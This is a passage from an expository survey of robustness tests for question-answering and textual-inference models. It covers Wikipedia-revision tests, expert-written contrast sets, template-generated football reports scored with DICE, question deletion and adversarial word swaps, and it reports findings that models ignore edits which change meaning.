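4. Keep a passage if it has at least one question whose gold answers all still appear in the new text. For unanswerable questions, look for the plausible wrong answers that came with the dataset.

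The questions and gold answers stay the same. The last step checks only that the answer's words still appear in the passage, not that the passage still supports the answer.

The study covers nine datasets and 42 models. Wu and colleagues trained 16 of the models, all encoders (BERT and its relatives), on SQuAD. The other 26, including GPT-4o, generate text.

The edits barely affected the encoder models' F1 scores. The relative drop was between 0.21% and 1.0% on the original SQuAD, and between 0.41% and 1.52% on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. The largest drop in any category was 3.06%, for one model on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Ten of the sixteen models did slightly better on unanswerable questions after the edits, perhaps because the new text made them abstain a little more often.

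Drops this small show that the models are stable under ordinary editing, but not that they used the meaning of the passage. In one example, an editor rewrote most of a paragraph about building costs but kept the sentence "Construction projects can suffer from preventable financial problems," moving it from first place to second. All the encoder models correctly answered "What can construction projects suffer from?" before and after the edit. A model that always used the first sentence would have failed after the edit. But a model that only matched words would have passed, because the sentence contains every word of the question except "what".

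Wu and colleagues compared 384 cases in which at least one encoder model went from right to wrong after an edit with 384 in which every encoder model stayed right. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unedited in 34.5% of the cases that turned wrong and 71.5% of those that stayed right. So in most of the stable answerable cases, the edit did not change the words that a word-matching model would use. A model that answered from memory would also have passed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may have seen the test material in training.

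The same comparison suggests that the wording near the answer matters to the models. This does not prove that they use a shortcut, because edits to the answer sentence are also the most likely to alter the evidence. The kind of edit made little difference, since copy-editing, added detail and vandalism were about as common in the failures as in the successes. To check whether the questions were still answerable, two people answered 210 of the failed examples from the edited passages, and a third settled disagreements. They found the gold answer in 86% of cases. The rest could be invalid edits or human mistakes, and we can't tell which because these people did not also answer the original versions.

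### Language models on full and selected test sets

Wu and colleagues tested the language models on full sets and challenge sets, with very different results. The full sets contain every passage and question that the program kept. To build the challenge sets, they tried each pair of passages in both orders, treating either the older or the newer version as the original, and kept the order that produced more failures by encoder models. They then removed every question on which no encoder model had failed, which left 234 questions from the original SQuAD and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

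The table shows the change in each model's score as a percentage of its score before the edit. For Flan-T5-XL the score is F1. For the others, it is the share of replies that contain a gold answer, or that decline to answer an unanswerable question.

| Model | SQuAD, full | SQuAD, challenge | SQuAD 2.0, full | SQuAD 2.0, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | −0.98 | −11.05 | −1.37 | −12.79 |
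| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89 | −8.62 | −0.92 | −7.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38 | −15.61 | +0.39 | −9.59 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39 | −13.20 | −1.28 | −6.58 |
| Falcon 7B | −0.88 | −6.40 | −5.38 | −28.28 |

On the full sets, most language models were as stable as the encoder models. On the challenge sets, edits that misled encoder models often misled language models too, even though the language models were not used to select the edits. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the SQuAD challenge set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set. These figures do not estimate the effect of an ordinary edit, because the selection removed edits that had done no harm.

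The selection also favours edits that do more than reword. One question is which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the University of Chicago, and the original passage names Jon Corzine. The revised passage keeps Corzine but adds several other graduates, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs, who is in effect an unintended distractor. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both switched their answer to the chief operating officer.

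Language models were less stable on the other seven datasets, even without this selection. Across 13 open models, the average drop was 3.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 4.7% on HotpotQA and 8.6% on TyDi QA. It was between 11.0% and 12.7% on three sets of questions that people had written to fool earlier models. Gemma 2 9B lost between 10.8% and 13.6% on those three sets, compared with 0.9% on SQuAD. The models may therefore be stable on SQuAD partly because its questions are easy.

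The largest average drop, 22.2%, was on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. Wu and colleagues think the edits disrupt numerical reasoning. Some of the gold answers may also have become wrong. If a question asks for the difference between two figures, an editor who updates one of them changes the correct answer, but the old answer may still appear somewhere in the passage and so pass the program's check. The human check covered only failures on SQuAD 2.0, so it doesn't show how often this happened on DROP.

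## Small meaning-changing edits written by experts or generated from templates

To build a contrast set, experts make small edits to test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer, and record the right answer for each edited version. Because the edits are small, most of the wording that a shortcut relies on stays in place, so a model that uses the shortcut will tend to repeat its old answer.

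### Contrast sets and the local decision boundary

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed contrast sets and applied them to ten datasets. They picture every possible input as a point on a plane, labelled with its gold answer, and the decision boundary as the line between regions with different labels. If the true boundary winds about but the people who collected the dataset sampled only some parts of the plane, a straight line may separate all the collected points correctly. A random split leaves the same gaps in the training and test data, so a model that has learned the straight line still gets a high test score.

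Filling every gap would take far too many examples. Gardner and colleagues instead choose single test examples, which they call pivots, and add a few points close to each one. If *x* is a pivot, the local decision boundary around it is the set of all nearby inputs with their gold answers:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Here *d* is a distance between inputs, ε is the largest distance allowed, and *y*′ is the gold answer for *x*′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, typically one in which *y*′ differs from the pivot's gold answer. A model passes a contrast set if it answers every member correctly, including the pivot. Consistency is the share of contrast sets the model passes.

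Tramèr and colleagues showed that simple distance measures do not track meaning. Gardner and colleagues do not try to define a distance for text. They let experts judge which edits are small and which to include. The formula therefore explains the idea of a contrast set but not how to write one.

Consistency can reveal a fixed habit that accuracy doesn't. One of the ten datasets tests a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase that begins with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that always made the same choice would be right on one version of each pair, so its average accuracy would be 50% and its consistency 0%. Tossing a coin would also average 50%, but with a consistency of 25%. The parser that Gardner and colleagues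 tested was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, which looks a little better than chance. But its consistency was 17.3%, lower than a coin toss would give. It nearly always chose according to the words before the phrase and ignored the words in the phrase itself.

### Who writes the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's builders write its contrast sets, ideally before releasing the dataset, because they know which abilities they meant to test. They can list these abilities, choose examples from the test set, and edit each example with the list in mind. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Crowdworkers would be cheaper, but it is hard to explain to them what a dataset is supposed to test.

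Programs can't easily replace experts either, because a program usually has to be able to do the task to work out the new answer. By 2025 language models were good enough for people to try using them. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets (2025)* describes sets of 3,000 examples each that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote for textual inference, a task in which a model judges how two sentences are related. Such sets are much larger than expert-written ones, but their gold answers are only as reliable as the model that wrote them.

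Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the writing. Some designers show writers a model's answers and keep the examples it gets wrong, and others use a program to search for edits that one model handles badly. Gardner and colleagues object that this fits the test to that model's quirks. Jia and Liang's results support this objection, since the AddAny text that drastically lowered one network's score lowered three others' scores much less. Gardner and colleagues do let designers try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena are worth the effort.

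Using a model to find edits can also expose weaknesses that experts would not think to test. Few experts would have thought of adding a second question mark, as Ribeiro and colleagues' search did. The failures are not always specific to one model. The Wikipedia revisions that Wu and colleagues selected because they misled encoder models also lowered GPT-4o's score. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020) point out that adversarial methods can produce examples automatically and that designers can train models on them, though they share the worry about bias.

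The better choice depends on what the score is for. A search with a model is good at finding that model's errors, but a test that compares several models should not favour or disadvantage one of them in advance. Using a model to collect data also does not guarantee that the data are free of shortcuts. DROP and Quoref, two of the ten datasets, were collected with a model that filtered out questions it could already answer, yet later models still did much worse on the contrast sets for both. Experts are not fully neutral either. Gardner and colleagues admit that people who write contrast sets long after a dataset's release, as they did, may be influenced by what they know about existing models.

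### Three kinds of edit to DROP

DROP asks questions that involve counting, sorting or arithmetic about passages on American football games, census results and wars. Gardner and colleagues noticed several patterns that make some of these questions too easy. The most common answer to a "How many" question is 2. Questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. Many questions need no combination of facts at all. Three people spent about 16 hours writing and checking 947 edited examples, which form 623 contrast sets. They made three kinds of edit:

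- Adding reasoning steps. Football questions often had several steps already, such as finding the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns. The editors added similar steps to questions about other topics.
- Reversing the meaning of part of the question. "Shortest" became "longest", "later" became "earlier", and "How many countries" became "Which countries".
- Reordering events. For questions about which of two events happened first, the editors changed the order of the events in the question, their order in the passage, or their dates.

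One DROP passage reports that the Spanish regained Bahia, in Brazil, in the spring of 1625 and repulsed an attack that autumn. If the question is which event happened first, a model that always picks the event mentioned first in the passage will correctly choose the recapture of Bahia. If an editor moves the attack to the previous winter but leaves the sentences in the same order, the model will be wrong. Some edits in this group keep the gold answer, such as swapping the order in which the question names the two events.

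The model that Gardner and colleagues tested was MTMSN, a system for DROP built on top of BERT. It had an F1 of 79.9 on the original test questions. They sorted 100 of the edited examples by type and scored each group:

| Edit | Examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added reasoning steps | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reversed meaning | 37 | 53.2 |
| Reordered events | 25 | 47.3 |

Adding reasoning steps lowered scores the least, though it should have lowered them the most if the edits worked only by making the questions harder. Reordering events adds no reasoning step, yet it reduced the score to roughly what a model would get by picking one of the two events at random, as one would expect if the model relies partly on the order of the text. But the groups are small, and the questions in them may have differed in difficulty before the edits.

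### Scores on four reading tasks

Besides DROP, the ten datasets include other reading tasks. Quoref tests whether a model can work out whom or what an expression such as "he" refers to. In ROPES, the model must apply a background passage about causes and effects, such as what makes plants grow, to a new situation. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ. Each model had trained on its dataset's ordinary training examples.

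| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The edits are simple. In BoolQ, one edit changed "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" to "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", which changes the answer from no to yes. In ROPES, another edit changed a statement that certain hormones make a plant grow to say that the hormones make it stop growing.

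To check that the edited examples were not just harder or badly made, the researchers answered at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets, and nobody answered questions they had edited. On ROPES, human scores fell by 3.0 points and the model's by 15.2, so difficulty explains little of the model's loss. The evidence from Quoref is weaker, because human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. With about 100 pairs, some of the human loss could be chance, but some of the edits may also be unclear. In one passage, the secret agent Matt Helm must stop "the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets". The editor added "even though he is" before "armed" to make clear that the gadgets belong to Tung-Tze, but a careful reader might have read it that way before the edit. The model's score fell most on DROP, which has no human score for comparison.

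The Quoref edits also include both edits that change the answer and edits that keep it. Some add sentences between a pronoun and the name it refers to, which makes the link harder to follow without changing the answer. Therefore, not all of the drop on Quoref is evidence of overstability.

Consistency scores also need careful interpretation, because they depend on the size of the contrast sets and on how a model's errors are spread among them. Every ROPES set has one original and one edited example. If success on the two were independent, consistency would be about 0.477 × 0.325 ≈ 16%. The actual figure is 17.6%, with a slightly looser criterion for a correct answer. So a right answer to the original question was hardly any sign that the model could answer the edited one.

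On BoolQ, by contrast, the model's errors were concentrated in certain sets. The sets contain nearly five edited examples each, so independent errors would give a consistency of only about 17% (0.861 × 0.711⁴·⁸), but the model reached 59.0%. That result is better than it may seem next to DROP's 39.0%, because DROP's sets have only one or two edited examples.

### Football reports with one altered sentence

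Experts need time to write edits and must start again for each dataset. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) uses a program to generate both the passages and the edits. The program first generates the events of a football match, including the players, times and distances. It then selects an event to alter and turns the events into sentences, using 25 templates and a set of grammar rules. It can work out the correct answer before and after the edit from these events, without interpreting any text.

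Each report has three versions. In one example, the question is "Who scored the farthest goal?" and a later sentence in every version describes Amanda Collins scoring from 23 metres.

| Version | Sentence about Naomi Daniel | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | She curled in a goal from 26 metres | Naomi Daniel |
| Altered | She almost curled in a goal from 26 metres | Amanda Collins |
| Control | The program removes the sentence | Amanda Collins |

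A model could answer the baseline version by returning the name that appears next to the word "goal" and the largest distance. This rule also gives the right answer for the control version, but it fails on the altered one because Naomi Daniel's name is still next to the largest distance.

Schlegel and colleagues call such edits semantics-altering modifications. The program can insert words and phrases such as "almost", "couldn't", "was prevented from", "didn't succeed in" and "lacked the nerve to". The test has 4,200 reports, each with six sentences and one to three alterations. The reports mention about 11 names on average, so a model has many wrong answers to choose from.

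### How DICE uses the control version

The models had trained on Wikipedia passages or news articles, so they might fail on football reports for reasons that have nothing to do with "almost". A model might not know how to find the farthest goal, for instance, or might not realise that "slotted in from 23 metres" describes one. To allow for this, Schlegel and colleagues count only the reports for which a model answered both the baseline and the control version correctly. Their measure is called DICE, for Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation:

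DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺ ∩ C⁺| / |B⁺ ∩ C⁺|

B⁺, I⁺ and C⁺ are the sets of reports for which the model correctly answered the baseline, altered and control versions, respectively. I stands for "intervention", their name for the altered version. Vertical bars denote the number of reports in a set, and ∩ denotes the reports that belong to all the sets joined by the symbol.

Suppose a model gets both the baseline and the control right for 300 of 1,000 reports, and answers the altered version correctly for 57 of those 300. Its DICE score is 57/300 = 19%. If it also got 40 altered versions right among the other 700 reports, its plain accuracy on altered versions would be 97/1,000, or 9.7%. That lower figure would include failures that the model's unfamiliarity with football reports, rather than the alterations, may have caused.

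If a model names Amanda Collins in the control, it can find her goal when nothing competes with it. If it also answers the baseline correctly, the question itself is unlikely to be the problem. The remaining explanation for a wrong answer on the altered version is how the model handles the altered sentence.

This still doesn't reveal which shortcut the model uses. A model that always names the first scorer would give the same answers as one that looks for the largest distance. Both would return Naomi Daniel for the baseline, Amanda Collins for the control, where Daniel's sentence is removed, and Naomi Daniel for the altered version. The two shortcuts have only one thing in common, which is that they ignore "almost".

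As with the word matcher and the Oslo clinic, the name of the mistake depends on which version the altered one is compared with. If a model answers "Naomi Daniel" on the altered version, that is overstability relative to the baseline. Relative to the control, it is oversensitivity, because the altered sentence acts as an added distractor.

### How models and people did

Schlegel and colleagues tested twelve models, training each one separately on SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA (questions about news articles) and DROP. The average DICE score was 19, compared with 5 for picking names and numbers at random. The best score was 40, from a large version of ALBERT trained on DROP. Crowdworkers gave correct answers for 87% of a sample of 100 altered passages, with a margin of error of seven points. This shows that most of the passages were clear to people, although the figure is plain accuracy rather than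 a DICE score.

Small differences in SQuAD scores could accompany large differences in DICE. The smaller version of RoBERTa had an F1 of 89.9 on SQuAD and a DICE of 8, while the largest ALBERT had an F1 of 94.4 and a DICE of 29. Larger models generally did better. More varied training data did not help, since an ALBERT trained on a mixture of all four datasets had a DICE of 20, below the average of 27 for the same model trained on each dataset separately. Adverbs such as "almost" and "nearly" were the hardest type of alteration, with an average DICE of 14.

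When a model failed on the altered version after answering the other two correctly, it gave the baseline answer in 82% of cases. A model that was merely confused by "almost" would be expected to give that answer far less often, because it could have named any of the other players. The models treated the altered sentence as though the inserted words were not there.

### Did the models only lack training examples?

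The models' low scores may reflect their training data more than any inability to read, if they never had to learn these distinctions. Schlegel and colleagues found words like "almost" in 5% of SQuAD's training passages, 14% of HotpotQA's, 5% of DROP's and 22% of NewsQA's, so the models had seen such words. But when the researchers read 400 passages with such a word close to an answer, along with the 647 questions about them, they found only one case where the word changed the correct answer. In 4% of cases, the gold answer was given without taking the word into account. Learning how "almost" changes a sentence's meaning would therefore have done little to improve a model's performance on these datasets.

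They also trained a BERT model on 12,000 baseline reports and 12,000 altered ones, using separate templates for training and testing. Its DICE score, which leaves out reports whose baseline version the model got wrong, was 98. Its plain accuracy was lower, at 81% on baseline versions and 79% on altered ones. Some of this success came from regularities in how the program builds its reports. A model that saw none of the question's words except possible answers still got 28% of altered versions right, compared with 5% for random guessing. Even so, the result shows that a network of this type can learn to respond to the inserted words.

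The reply is therefore right about the cause, but the models are still using a shortcut. A model trained on data in which "almost" never affected the answer has learned to ignore the word. This fits the definition of a shortcut because it works well on those datasets but fails on passages that people find easy.

A later experiment casts doubt on what the trained models had learned. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, added 500 baseline and 500 altered reports to SQuAD and trained a RoBERTa model on the mixture. Its DICE was 94, on a version of the measure that leaves out the control. They then moved the adverb, so that "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away" became "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away." She did score in the second sentence, so a model that understood "almost"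 should have given her name. The trained models got 0.03% of such examples right. They had replaced one shortcut with another, which was to reject any sentence that contained one of these words. Finding this new shortcut required an edit that keeps the baseline answer.

### Both kinds of edit on textual inference

Textual inference allows a direct comparison between edits that keep the answer and edits that change it. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice is playing piano" count as a contradiction.

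Li and colleagues generated both kinds of edit with the same program. It analyses a sentence with a detailed, hand-built grammar of English, changes the resulting representation of the sentence's meaning, and uses the grammar to turn the new representation back into sentences. A language model, GPT-2, then picks the most natural sentence. The grammar limits which sentences the program can handle, and the program transformed only about a fifth of the pairs.

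The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa-large model trained on unedited examples and tested on pairs from the MNLI dataset. Each row covers the pairs to which the program could apply that row's edit.

| Edit | Gold label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences begin "It is Alice who" or similar | Same | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| Both sentences become passive | Same | 95.3 | 91.0 |
| First sentence gets "may" | Becomes neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 |
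| First sentence in the past, second in the future | Becomes neutral | 91.6 | 42.0 |
| First sentence in the future, second in the past | Becomes neutral | 93.2 | 5.4 |

Li and colleagues' first two edits alone would have made the model look fairly robust. On the others, it usually still predicted a contradiction or implication after a single "may" or a change of tense had removed it. This suggests that the model relied on word overlap between the two sentences, which these edits hardly affect.

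Some of the new labels are wrong, however. Three experts checked 100 of the edited pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels that were meant to stay the same, but only 76% of those meant to change. For example, the program's rule labels "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" as neutral, but they still contradict each other. If the model was marked wrong on every pair whose label the experts rejected, those labels would account for up to about 24 points of a drop. The drops range from 50 to 88 points, so wrong labels could explain a good part of the smallest drop but not most of the larger ones, unless they were much more common for some edits.

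Two other features of the test could exaggerate the difference. All three label-changing edits lead to "neutral", so a model that was reluctant to choose this label would fail on all of them. The edited sentences were also unusual. Among the MNLI sentences that the program could analyse, only 0.58% contained "may" in the relevant sense, and no pair combined past and future tenses. As with "almost" in the football reports, the model had had little reason to learn what these words and forms do. (Li and colleagues also report a figure that they call consistency, but they define it as giving the same label before and after an edit, whether or not the label is right.)

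Thatikonda and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer language models in 2026. Besides the answer-preserving edits to logic puzzles described earlier, they made single edits that changed the answer, such as replacing "or" with "and". The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the unedited problems. FOLIO asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, and Deduction contains puzzles about ordering objects.

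| Model | FOLIO, answer kept | FOLIO, answer changed | Deduction, answer kept | Deduction, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | +3.1 | −8.2 |

On FOLIO, label-changing edits again lowered accuracy much more than label-preserving edits. Part of the reason may be that the models sometimes gave the old answer. Llama3-8B did so on 42% of the changed problems, Gemma3-27B on 28% and Qwen3-4B on 16%. Some of these will be ordinary mistakes, since FOLIO has few possible answers and a wrong guess will often match the old one. Thatikonda and colleagues think the models may have learned patterns that connect the original problems with their answers. They make an exception for Qwen3-4B, which lost over 20 points without giving the old answer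 especially often, and suggest that the new problems were harder for it. A large drop after a label-changing edit is therefore weak evidence of overstability unless we also know which wrong answers the model gave.

### Results for newer models

Scores on the DROP contrast set have improved since 2020, but more slowly than one might expect from the general progress of language models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, had a consistency of 53.5%, compared with 39.0% for MTMSN, which had the advantage of training on DROP itself. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, reached only 35.5%. The most capable models of 2026 are far stronger than both o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so these figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

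Another contrastive dataset, CondaQA, tests how models handle negation. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation (2025)*, its builders took 1,289 Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and had crowdworkers edit each one in three ways. One edit paraphrases the negated sentence, one changes which part of the sentence the negation applies to (its scope), and one removes the negation. The paraphrase keeps the answers to the questions, but the other two edits can change them.

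Tan and Blanco (2026) tested small models on this dataset in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Llama 3.2 3B answered 58.9% of all questions correctly. It answered correctly on both the original and the paraphrase in 62.5% of the groups. On both the original and the version with a changed negation scope, it did so in only 30.1%, and on both the original and the version with the negation removed, in about 28%. It was correct on all versions in 14.8% of the groups. A tendency to keep the same answer when the passage is edited would produce this pattern.

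The gap is smaller for larger models. The consistency of o3-mini was 69.6% for paraphrases, 55.5% for changes of scope and 56.9% for removed negations, while people scored 93.6%, 86.5% and 88.2%. Label-changing edits were somewhat harder than paraphrases for people too, but o3-mini's score dropped by about twice as many points.

Some models from 2026 answer nearly every original question correctly but still contradict themselves when the question is reworded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models (2026)*, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini each answered 98.9% of the original logic questions correctly, but their consistency across whole families of reformulated questions was 86.6% and 60.3%, respectively. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason at length before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%, but this did not help GPT-5.4. The reasoning model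 o4-mini was the most consistent, at 96.9%. The questions have no passage to read, but as in Li and colleagues' results, the easiest change for most models was putting a sentence into the passive.

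## Changing the question so that the old answer is wrong

Questions are easier to edit than passages because they have only about a dozen words, and changing one name is often enough to make the old answer wrong. The passage then usually contains no answer, so the test only makes sense for a model that can abstain, as SQuAD 2.0 allows.

### How crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each crowdworker a whole Wikipedia article, with the existing SQuAD questions as inspiration. For each paragraph, the worker wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from that paragraph, and highlighted a plausible wrong answer to each. The instructions included an example of how to make a real question impossible to answer. The question "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" is changed to ask for the local government's definition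 instead. The paragraph mentions local government but does not include its definition, and the UN's definition remains as a tempting wrong answer.

The questions had to mention people, places or things from the paragraph, because otherwise a model could spot the unanswerable ones by their low word overlap. The plausible answer stops a model from abstaining just because the paragraph has no phrase of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A model that looks for a suitable name near the matching words will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

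The best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. The same type of model had scored 85.8 when trained and tested on the original SQuAD. The new questions were also much harder for models than ones made by a program. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested models on a mixture that included questions made unanswerable by Jia and Liang's rules, which swap names, numbers and antonyms. The best model scored 89.6 on that mixture and 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. A model can probably learn to recognise questions made by a few fixed rules, so a high score on them is weak evidence of careful reading.

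When the best model wrongly answered an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, it gave exactly the highlighted answer 55% of the time, compared with 46% for people. With AddSent, by contrast, a far smaller share of people's errors than of models' errors came from the added sentence. The highlighted answers in SQuAD 2.0 can mislead any reader who fails to notice that the question is unanswerable, so choosing one doesn't indicate a shortcut peculiar to models.

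SQuAD 2.0 also does not directly measure whether a model keeps an old answer that it should drop. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that unanswerable questions in such datasets have no matched answerable version. Its test creates matched pairs by deleting one example from a solvable language puzzle, so the two versions differ only in that example.

### Deleting words from the question

Another way to get matched versions is to remove words from a question and see whether the model still gives the same answer. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* did this for a model that answers questions about images. With every word except "color" deleted from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most of this came from guessing from the image, since the model kept about 44% of its original accuracy even with empty questions.

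The researchers also replaced the subject of each question with unrelated nouns such as "tweet" and "childhood". The model gave the same answer after the replacement for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. These results are for questions about images, and the researchers did not run the same tests on passages.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested deletion on SQuAD with the DrQA model. They defined the importance of a word *x*ᵢ in a question *x* as the probability the model loses when that word is missing:

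importance(*x*ᵢ) = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x* without *x*ᵢ)

A program looks for the shortest question that still produces the model's answer to the full question. It repeatedly removes one of the least important words, as long as the answer stays the same. The shortened questions had an average of 2.27 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

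People did much worse on the reduced questions than on the full ones. Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and gave them to two groups of crowdworkers. The group that saw the full versions had an F1 of 80.58, and the group that saw the reduced versions had an F1 of 31.72. The model's score could not fall, because the program never accepted a deletion that changed the model's answer.

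The question "did" has no gold answer, and a model trained on the original SQuAD cannot abstain, so the right output is unclear. A person forced to highlight a phrase would also have to guess, and the score of 31.72 shows that such guesses are sometimes right. The model's high confidence is easier to criticise than its answer. Feng and colleagues attribute this confidence to the fact that models are not trained to be unsure about fragments.

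An earlier stage of a reduction can be more informative than the final fragment. One passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program removed the word "Broncos" first. Without it, the question could be about either team, so a careful reader would be less sure of the answer, but the model's confidence in where the answer begins rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92.

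Even this shows only that the model can find the answer without the word "Broncos". It might still change its answer if the question said "Panthers". Deleting a word tests whether the model needs it, while replacing the word tests whether the model notices a conflict with the passage. A model that fills gaps with sensible guesses could fail the deletion test but pass the replacement test.

Deletion results also depend heavily on the dataset. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from textual-inference examples and gave the remaining text to eight large language models and an older trained model. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. With three labels, guessing gives 33% accuracy, so a model that falls from 93% to 63% has kept half its advantage. Models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72%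 of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models.

Memorized test material could explain such results, so they also built 368 new examples from text written after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their advantage on new examples in MNLI's style than on ones written without MNLI's known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a model's staying accurate after words are deleted is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. For the same reason, a SQuAD question that a model can answer from two words may just be easy because the passage contains only one likely answer.

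### Searching for a question that should have no answer

Welbl and colleagues replaced words instead of deleting them, so that the result would usually still be a proper question. Their main model was a large version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which had therefore learned to abstain. They tried two kinds of replacement:

- **Name swaps** replace a name with another of the same type. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?"
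- **Part-of-speech swaps** replace a word with another of the same grammatical class. "Patronized" becomes "betrayed".

The replacements came from SQuAD 2.0's training passages, which supplied an average of 5,126 names of each type and 2,337 words of each class.

Let *ŷ* be the model's answer to the original question *x*. An edited question *x*′ counts as a successful attack if the model still answers *ŷ* and is more confident in it than before:

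P(*ŷ* | *x*′) > P(*ŷ* | *x*)

This is stricter than the definition of overstability, which requires only that the answer stay the same. If the question is now unanswerable, a model that keeps its old answer with slightly less confidence is still wrong, but this does not count as a successful attack.

The program looks for such questions with a beam search, which develops several promising candidates at once:

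1. Make up to η randomly chosen replacements in the original question, each giving a new version.
2. Run the model on each version and compute Δ = P(*ŷ* | *x*′) − P(*ŷ* | *x*).
3. If any version has Δ > 0, stop and record a success.
4. Otherwise, keep the five versions with the highest Δ and make a further replacement in each. Give up after ρ rounds.

With η = 256 and ρ = 6, this takes at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs of the model per question.

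In the Fort Caroline example, BERT's confidence in "San Mateo" rose from 0.98 to 0.99 when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced the name of the fort. The passage says, "The Spanish renamed the fort San Mateo." The edited question still contains "renamed" and "Spanish", which also appear in that sentence, and the sentence gives only one new name. So a model can find the answer without checking what the Spanish renamed.

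The table gives the results for BERT. The lower rows come from a hand check of 100 successful attacks of each kind.

| | Name swaps | Part-of-speech swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one round, η = 32 | 34% | Over 60% |
| Success with the largest budget | 54.7% | 95% |
| Valid: new answer or no answer | 84% | 51% |
| Same answer still correct | 5% | 15% |
| Incoherent question | 5% | 24% |
| Grammatical error | 6% | 10% |

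Some of the attacks are invalid. One replaces "annual" with "every year" in a question about carriage fees, which does not change the correct answer. Another produces the incoherent question "Who built the monks?", which raises the same difficulty as a question reduced to "did".

Part-of-speech swaps and name swaps are about equally damaging once invalid attacks are removed. Multiplying each success rate by its share of valid attacks gives about 48% for part-of-speech swaps (95% × 0.51) and 46% for name swaps (54.7% × 0.84). Both figures are rough and probably too low, because the search stopped at its first success and may have missed a valid attack on some questions where that success was invalid.

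The success rates leave out questions on which BERT abstained, but include ones it had answered wrongly before the edit. Some attacks therefore preserved an answer that was already wrong, though they still show that the model ignored a change in the question.

RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, was vulnerable to name swaps on 34.5% of questions with the largest budget. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of those questions, but only 17.5% of the specific edits found with RoBERTa worked on BERT. Because the two models' vulnerable questions overlap so much, a quirk of one trained network is unlikely to explain the failures as a whole.

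With one round and η = 32, name swaps succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on the original SQuAD, twice the rate for a SQuAD 2.0 model, which had learned to abstain. The 70% is hard to interpret, however, because the original SQuAD model could not abstain when an edit made the question unanswerable. Welbl and colleagues lowered the success rate further by training on edited questions.

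### Which questions were vulnerable

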